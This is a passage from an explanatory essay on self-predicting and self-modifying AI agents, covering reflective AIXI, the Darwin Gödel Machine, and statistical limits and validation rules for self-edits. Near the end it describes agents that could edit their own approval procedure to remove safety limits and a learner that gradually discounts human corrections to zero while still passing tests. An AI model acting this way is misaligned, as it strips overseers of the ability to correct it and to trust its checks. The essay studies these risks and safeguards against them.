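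Still, an agent can start with a joint belief that links its own actions to those of others. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other copy gets 0. If an agent believes its copy will cooperate with probability $c$ regardless of its own choice, it expects $2c$ from cooperating and $1 + 2c$ from defecting, so it defects. If it believes its copy will make the same choice, it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. It then benefits from being predictable without first installing a program that must cooperate.

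### When actions go wrong

Uncertainty about one's own actions is useful if something can interfere with them. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. Suppose a successful visit to such a room is worth 1, a spoiled visit is worth 0, staying outside is worth 0.6, and half the visits are spoiled. AIXI can keep valuing a visit at 1, because it plans to behave properly next time and assumes it will follow that plan. A self-predicting agent learns that its actions in that room match its plans only half the time, so it values a visit at 0.5 and stays outside.

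The same uncertainty kept the swimmer on its island. An agent that assumes it will carry out its plans can't learn about the radiation, while one that doubts itself may pass up a plan it would have carried out. Wyeth thinks some such trade-off is unavoidable.

He tried to show that an agent's policy is nearly optimal if the agent has enough self-trust, meaning that it is nearly certain it will keep using its present decision rule. But he has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof doesn't account for the possibility that the agent underestimates the value of actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

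He also leaves open what happens when such an agent reads its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its next decision. Because its prior gives every finite history nonzero probability, it could still assign values to the actions it is almost certain it won't take, but those values would depend on hypotheses it considers extremely unlikely.

### Self-knowledge with limited capacity

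Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embedded agents. They say its serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, which leaves it unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent that already computes everything it needs has no use for a faster chip, a calculator or a notepad.

A limited agent has the opposite problem. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, observes that it can't use its present resources to work out what it would compute with greater ones, at least not before the environment moves on. His self-modeling agent learns from its record instead. After step $t$, it gives the action at each earlier step $i$ the value

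$$ov(h_{i-1}a_i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}.$$

The division scales the value of a short record up to that of an endless one. The agent adds these values to its observations, fits a model to the enlarged history, and takes the action for which the model predicts the highest value. It doesn't look further ahead, so it doesn't need to assume what form it will have later.

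Suppose a robot plugs in a second processor and then scores 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 in three steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted sum is 1.408, and dividing by 0.271 gives about 5.2. A steady score of 0.5 gives 5, so the result is some evidence in favour of adding processors. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose playing strength rises so regularly with search depth that one can predict an improved program's strength before building it.

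However, the recent entries are unreliable. A single lucky step with a score of 0.8 counts as $0.8/0.1 = 8$, as if the robot would keep scoring 0.8 forever. The record also reflects whatever the robot did after each action, including decisions it would no longer make.

Hibbard adds that such agents needn't face the Löbian obstacle. Our universe can hold at most about $10^{120}$ bits, so an agent could reason with a theory about finitely many objects, and a program can answer every question in such a theory. Doing so by checking all the cases could take far more time than is available in our universe, and Hibbard considers limited memory, limited speed and inaccurate models more serious problems than the Löbian obstacle.

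In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski and colleagues derive the limit from the agent being part of the world. They prove that the number of cells inside the agent bounds its capacity, so it can't produce some behaviours. An agent with ten internal cells, each on or off, has 1,024 internal states. Without input, its behaviour must start to repeat within 1,024 steps.

The goal they propose for such an agent, behaviour that is complex but predictable from its past, has an exact measure, which they call "interactivity":

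$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}),$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the behaviour. A robot that turns left forever scores low because its future is simple, and one that follows coin tosses scores low because its past doesn't help to predict its future.

No program can compute $K$ in general, so the experiments compare the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. The agent observes only its own actions and tries to choose ones that are hard for the frozen copy to predict but easy for the learning one. Policies using deep networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear component, soon failed at this. Deep linear networks kept succeeding by producing slowly changing waves, and did much better with more layers. So even an agent that fully controls what it observes can find it hard to stay predictable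 to itself while it changes.

### From predicting to editing

Self-AIXI always chooses its actions by the same rule, and only its forecast of that rule changes. None of its actions replaces the rule, and no part of the model compares possible replacements.

Wyeth's treatment of corrupted actions comes closest to filling this gap. He uses a function that turns the action an agent selects into the one that occurs. This function could change every command into "turn right" once the robot has given the command to overwrite its program. An agent that assigned some probability to this function would value the overwrite by what the robot would actually do afterwards. This is the realistic value function of Everitt and colleagues, except that the agent learns to predict what each name does instead of knowing it perfectly.

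But Wyeth's argument that the agent's estimates become accurate assumes that every action always has some fixed chance of occurring. After the overwrite, only "turn right" occurs. The robot also can't learn from repeated attempts, because after the first one it no longer acts on what it has learned. It would have to predict the result from other evidence, such as the text of the new program or what happened to another robot, and the convergence theorems don't establish how soon it would get that right.

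## What happens when tests replace proofs?

A robot that overwrites its only program gets just one attempt, so programmers let a program edit a copy of itself and test the copy first. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with a large language model, a program trained on text that can also write code. The researchers named the system after Schmidhuber's machine but dropped the requirement for proofs, which they regard as impossible in practice for most changes. For example, a new testing tool might help an agent in one setting and hinder it in another, and the only way to find out is to try it.

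### An archive of coding agents

Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which contains the agent's tools, its prompts and the order in which it works. The first agent has only two tools. One runs commands, and the other views and overwrites whole files. Each round of the process then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent keeps some chance.
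2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. The system discards it if it doesn't compile or can no longer edit code.
4. Every other new agent joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Promising agents attempt more tasks, so that their scores become more reliable.

The agents can't change the language model, the archive or the rule for picking parents. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, each version of the Python code is a policy name, which the language model and the computer together interpret. Their agent knows in advance what every name does, but here nobody knows what a new version does until it has been tested. A bad change does little harm because the parent stays in the archive. The parent writes its successor, but the fixed outer loop selects which agents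 produce further versions.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix problems in existing Python projects, and in Polyglot, it must write solutions in several programming languages. They also tested the best agents with other language models, and tested each agent on the benchmark it had not evolved on.

| Test | First agent solves | Best agent solves |
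|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used for selection | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent with o3-mini as its model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The changes behind these gains are ordinary engineering. The SWE-bench agents learned to view a file by line and to replace a single string instead of the whole file. They also tried a task several times and called a language model again to choose the best attempt. A run took about two weeks.

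Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. Hibbard's agent, which changes itself only for a strict gain, would have rejected both. A Gödel machine could have accepted them, but only with a proof that the later benefit would outweigh the loss. The archive lets the search continue from lower-scoring agents without knowing whether their descendants will improve.

Zhang and colleagues compared their system with two simpler ones. In one, the initial agent wrote all the modifications, and the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that agents in the full system get better at modifying agents. The other had no archive and always built on the latest version that could still edit code, however badly it scored, so one bad change held back everything after it. It also did worse than the full system, but that doesn't show that an archive beats the obvious alternative of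 always building on the best agent so far.

### How much of a score is luck?

The highest scorer among many agents tends to have been lucky in its tests. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 30 per cent, the luckiest would on average solve about 44 per cent of 60 tasks. On SWE-bench, the strongest candidates had to attempt another 140 tasks, which reduces the effect of luck, although their final scores still include the first 60.

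The best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection but 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark, while the first agent's score hardly changed. This is the kind of gap one would expect from luck. But luck can't explain most of the gain, because the SWE-bench agent, which evolved without any Polyglot tasks, doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot.

Another weakness of the SWE-bench figures is that language models have probably seen the benchmark's tasks in training, according to Zhang and colleagues. That could raise the first agent's score as well as the best agent's, so it is more a reason to doubt how high the scores are than to doubt the improvement.

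The method also assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks will be better at modifying itself. This is plausible because self-modification is a coding task, but the connection is weaker in the Polyglot experiment, where o3-mini powered the agents during the tests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered them when they rewrote their code.

Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, repeated selection could make the problem worse with each generation. They therefore ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change for people to review.

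### Editing the rule for edits

Later systems have relaxed some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task rather than in a separate phase for self-modification.

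The same survey covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent X solves 40 per cent of the tasks and its two children solve 38 and 37, while agent Y solves 30 per cent and its children solve 45 and 50. Y's clade has the higher average, at about 42 per cent against 38, even though X outscores Y. Comparing clades is closer to the Gödel machine's comparison, which also counts later rewrites, but clade averages still rely on descendants that already exist.

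People have also begun to use self-modifying agents outside experiments. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* describes MOSS, which rewrites the source code of agents in everyday use and tests each change on tasks where the agent failed. A user must approve the new version, and MOSS restores the old one if the new one fails its health checks.

### Five parts that can change

None of these systems has a theorem about how well the final agent will do on new tasks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when such a guarantee is possible. Their agent learns from labelled examples and can then change the way it learns. They divide the agent into five parts and study one at a time, holding the other four fixed.

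| Part | Example of an edit | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Allow more complicated rules | Can destroy it |
| Architecture | Add layers to a network | Depends on which rules the new network can express |
| Algorithm | Train for longer | Can't restore it if the set of rules is too rich |
| Substrate | Move to another computer | None, unless the new computer is less general or the move changes the set of rules |
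| Metacognition | Change how the agent approves edits | Can protect it by rejecting dangerous edits |

The guarantee comes from statistical learning theory. There, a set of rules is learnable if some learner, given enough examples, will probably find a rule almost as good as the best in the set. The number of examples needed may depend on how close to the best the rule must be and how probable that result must be, but not on the distribution the examples are drawn from.

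This is possible only if the set of rules isn't too rich. The usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points for which the rules in the set can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. If the VC dimension is at most $K$ and the agent has $n$ independent examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error rate of every rule on the examples differs from its true error rate by at most

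$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. The agent can then trust whichever rule fits the examples best, because it can trust the measured error of all of them.

### The polynomial that fits everything

Wang and colleagues use polynomials as their example. Suppose a vacuum cleaner predicts which spots in a corridor will be dirty by computing a polynomial of each spot's distance from the door. A positive result means "dirty", and any other result means "clean". A polynomial of degree 1 can switch between "clean" and "dirty" once along the corridor, and one of degree $k$ can switch at most $k$ times. The polynomials of degree $k$ or less can therefore produce any pattern on $k+1$ spots. On $k+2$ spots they can't produce the alternating pattern, which needs $k+1$ switches, so their VC dimension is $k+1$.

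If the robot has records of 150 spots, a polynomial of degree 149 can match them all, even if the dirt is completely random. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that the polynomial will predict the next spot correctly.

Suppose the robot can now edit itself by raising the degree by one. The old polynomials remain available, so the best fit to the records can't get worse. If its utility function rewards a better fit and adds a small bonus for a richer set of rules, the robot can prove at every step that the edit raises its utility, so it never stops raising the degree. Without the bonus, it would stop once it matched every record, at degree 149 at the latest, which is already far too high to learn anything from 150 records.

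Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with such a bonus can destroy its own ability to learn in this way. Few designers would reward complexity for its own sake, which limits how far the result applies to real systems. But Wang and colleagues point out that any agent whose edits can enlarge its set of rules without limit risks losing the guarantee, even without the bonus.

Their agent demands a formal proof before each edit, as a Gödel machine does, but of a much weaker claim. It has to prove only that

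$$u(\text{new state}) > u(\text{present state}),$$

where $u$ is computed from the agent's state, its surroundings and the evidence it has now. A Gödel machine has to compare whole futures. If the robot's utility were the dirt it will collect over its lifetime, and its axioms were true, it couldn't prove that a useless polynomial of degree 149 was an improvement. The destruction theorem is therefore about agents that judge an edit by its immediate effect. Systems that select by test scores do this too, apart from attempts such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine to look further ahead.

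### Which sets of rules can the agent reach?

An agent that edits itself passes through a series of rule sets, $H_0, H_1, H_2, \dots$ What matters for the guarantee is every set it could reach under its own rule for accepting edits. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the collection of all the rules in all those sets. The main theorem is that learning guarantees survive self-modification exactly when

$$\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{G}) < \infty.$$

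If the dimension is at most $K$, the bound on the difference between measured and true error holds for all reachable rules at once, so it holds for whichever set the agent ends up with. The number of examples a learner needs grows in proportion to the dimension, so if the dimension is infinite, no number is enough for every distribution.

An earlier version of the paper limited the VC dimension of each reachable set separately, which isn't enough. Suppose every edit leaves the robot with one fixed rule about which spots are dirty. A set with a single rule has VC dimension 0, because it can't produce both answers for even one spot. But if the robot can choose an edit that installs any rule, its choice among edits has unlimited capacity, and it can match random dirt perfectly. The current version limits the VC dimension of all the reachable sets combined.

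Shrinking can be as harmful as growth. Suppose the robot only has to learn the distance beyond which a very long corridor is dirty. The possible rules have a VC dimension of 1, so they are easy to learn. If the robot moves its software to a device with 8 bits of lasting memory, it can end up in only 256 states, so it can distinguish at most 256 distances, however many records it sees. Wang and colleagues prove that no learner with a fixed number of memory states can learn this set of rules. They compare the move to the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent accepts an operation that leaves it as intelligent as a stone. A capacity limit doesn't prevent this loss, and the theorem holds only while the underlying machine stays general enough.

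An obvious objection to the theory is that modern neural networks often predict well with far more parameters than training examples. This is consistent with the theorem, because a network can lose the guarantee that covers every possible distribution and still do well on the actual one. Wang and colleagues reply that a single large network may generalise well, but an agent that keeps adding capacity over hundreds of edits accumulates risk. They argue this by analogy with their theorem and don't prove that the networks people use stop generalising well after many edits.

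### Two conditions for an edit

Wang and colleagues propose the Two-Gate rule to keep the agent's edits safe. The designers fix a collection of rules with VC dimension at most $K$ in advance and set aside a validation set of examples the agent doesn't train on. The agent accepts an edit only if the new set of rules lies inside the fixed collection and the error on the validation set falls by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and $\tau$ is the minimum improvement the designers require.

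Write $R$ for the true error and $\hat R$ for the error on the validation set. Then

$$R(\text{new}) \le \hat R(\text{new}) + \varepsilon \le \hat R(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau) + \varepsilon \le R(\text{old}) - \tau.$$

The new rule's measured error may be up to $\varepsilon$ too low, and the old rule's up to $\varepsilon$ too high, so the measured error must fall by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$ to guarantee a true fall of $\tau$. If $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\tau = 0.02$, the measured error must fall by at least 0.08.

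The designers can use the same validation set for any number of edits, because the bound covers every rule in the collection from the start. They must choose the collection and the thresholds before they look at the validation set. The number of accepted edits is also limited. If the robot starts with a true error of 0.40, the best rule in the collection has a true error of 0.35, and $\tau$ is 0.01, the robot can accept at most five edits.

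The agent is not guaranteed to get that far. The earlier version compared the final rule with the best in the whole fixed collection, but the corrected proof compares it only with the best in the set where the agent stops, which is its starting set if it never finds an acceptable edit.

The rule also needs protection from the agent, which could remove the capacity limit if it could edit its own approval procedure. Wang and colleagues therefore require that this procedure either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its procedure for selecting agents fixed, although it has no capacity limit. Hyperagents makes the modification procedure editable, so it would need a separate argument that Wang and colleagues' assumption holds.

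### The experiments

An earlier version of the paper reports two experiments on artificial data that are not in the current version. In the first, two agents could each raise the degree of a polynomial step by step up to 30. Each had 150 training examples and 60 for validation, with 35 per cent of the labels deliberately wrong. One agent followed the Two-Gate rule, while the other accepted any increase in capacity that didn't raise its training error. On 1,000 test examples, the Two-Gate agent's final error was 0.350 and the other's was 0.409, averaged over five runs.

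Wang and colleagues call this a 17 per cent improvement, dividing the difference by the lower figure. Dividing by the higher figure gives 14 per cent. If the test labels were wrong as often as the training labels, even a perfect rule would have an error of about 0.35, so the Two-Gate agent did about as well as possible.

The experiment supports caution in general more than it supports the theorem. With a capacity limit of 31, 60 validation examples and a constant of $c = 1$, $\varepsilon$ would be about 0.75. The measured error would then have to fall by more than 1.5, which is impossible because it can't exceed 1. The experiment used $c = 0.10$, which reduces $\varepsilon$ to about 0.075, but the paper doesn't show that such a small constant is safe. The capacity limit may also have had no effect. Polynomials of degree 30 in a single input have a VC dimension of exactly 31, so by that measure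 the limit excluded nothing and the validation test was the only constraint.

In the second experiment, the set of rules stayed the same, but the agent could change its learning algorithm by deciding how long to train. An agent that stopped once the sizes of its training steps added up to a fixed total kept a small gap between its training and test errors. An agent that trained for all 50,000 steps ended with a larger, lasting gap.

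### Gains on failures, losses on successes

The Two-Gate rule is based on one overall error rate. Developers of coding agents often worry more specifically that a change made to fix some failures will make the agent fail tasks it used to get right. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* starts from this worry. Its agent keeps the same language model and edits only the harness around it.

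Let $Z$ be the share of the agent's attempts that fail. The expected change in reward from an edit splits into two parts:

$$\text{gain} = L + (1-Z)\times(\text{average change on tasks it got right}),$$

where $L$ is $Z$ times the average change on failed tasks. A language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so the same task can count partly in each group. Let $D$ be the average size of the change on tasks the agent got right, counting gains and losses alike. In the worst case every such change is a loss, so the gain is at least $L - (1-Z)D$.

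Suppose an agent fails 40 per cent of its tasks, and a new search tool raises its average reward on those tasks by 0.2. Then $L = 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. If $D$ is 0.1, the losses on the other tasks are at most $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$, so the tool raises average reward by at least 0.02 overall. If $D$ is 0.15, the losses could reach 0.09, so the tool is no longer guaranteed to help, although it may still do so.

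The developers have to estimate these quantities from a sample of user tasks. The paper's validation rule, which is also called Two-Gate but contains no capacity limit, sets a minimum $\tau$ for the estimate of $L$ and a maximum $\delta$ for the estimate of $D$. It also demands that

$$\Delta = \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat Z + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D) > 0,$$

where $\hat Z$ is the estimated failure rate and the $\varepsilon$ terms are the possible errors in the three estimates. With $\tau = 0.08$, $\delta = 0.1$ and errors of 0.01 each, $\Delta$ is about 0.003, so the tool can pass. If the errors are 0.02 each, $\Delta$ is about $-0.014$ and the rule rejects the same tool. The developers would have to test more tasks to find out whether it helps.

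The guarantee is that, at each step, the agent has at most a small probability $\beta$ of adopting an edit whose true gain is below $\Delta$. The chance that an adopted edit falls short can be much higher. If $\beta$ is 1 per cent and the agent adopts an edit at only 2 per cent of its steps, up to half of the adopted edits could fall short.

Over many steps, the guaranteed gains add up, and so do the chances of error. To keep the total chance of error at 1 per cent over 100 steps, the developers could allow 0.01 per cent per step. This addresses the risk of errors compounding from one successor to the next, but each step then needs more evidence. The developers also need new reference data after each adoption, because the new agent fails on different tasks.

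### Why a reliable agent can get stuck

A validation rule can accept only what the agent proposes. If each attempt at an edit has a 2 per cent chance of meeting the requirements, 50 independent attempts have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one suitable edit. The paper also constructs a case where one successful change raises the agent's score but leaves it with no chance of producing another. Zhang and colleagues assume this does not happen when they use coding scores to measure both performance and the ability to improve.

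The rule also has a ceiling. It treats the whole permitted change on successful tasks as a possible loss, so it can't approve anything once the agent's expected reward reaches

$$1 - (1-Z)\,\delta - \varepsilon_\Sigma,$$

where $\varepsilon_\Sigma$ combines the errors of estimation. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon_\Sigma = 0.05$, the ceiling is 0.86. An agent that earns 0.9 still has failures to fix, but this rule can never approve a fix. A second rule in the paper measures each candidate's actual losses and can go further. But as the remaining gains get smaller, detecting them can take more and more tests.

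### What the tests take for granted

Wang and colleagues assume that all examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A robot that acts on its predictions breaks this assumption. If the vacuum cleaner predicts dirt near the door and cleans there every morning, the door area will be clean at noon, and the new records will make a correct prediction look wrong. The models of Everitt and colleagues include this feedback, but in the learning theory the agent's predictions don't affect what it sees next.

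The harness theory partly accounts for changing tasks by subtracting the total shift in the task distribution from the guaranteed gain. If the adopted edits guarantee a gain of 0.04 and the task distribution has shifted by 0.05, no gain is guaranteed. The result is useful only when people can bound the shift in advance.

The agent can't change its goal in either theory. The utility function isn't among the five parts in the learning theory, and the harness theory keeps the reward for each task fixed. Wang, Dorchen and Jin revise the list of parts in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, replacing architecture and substrate with memory and the reward interface. They describe a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections and gradually reduces the weight of the corrections towards zero. Its performance may keep improving, and its set of rules needn't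 grow, so every step could pass both a validation test and a capacity limit. They suggest testing directly how much a batch of corrections still changes the learner.

Tests on a sample can also miss rare behaviour. Program D rests forever if a warning light comes on, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in each run. A perfect planner refuses D, but a developer who tries it in 1,000 independent runs has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing the light come on.
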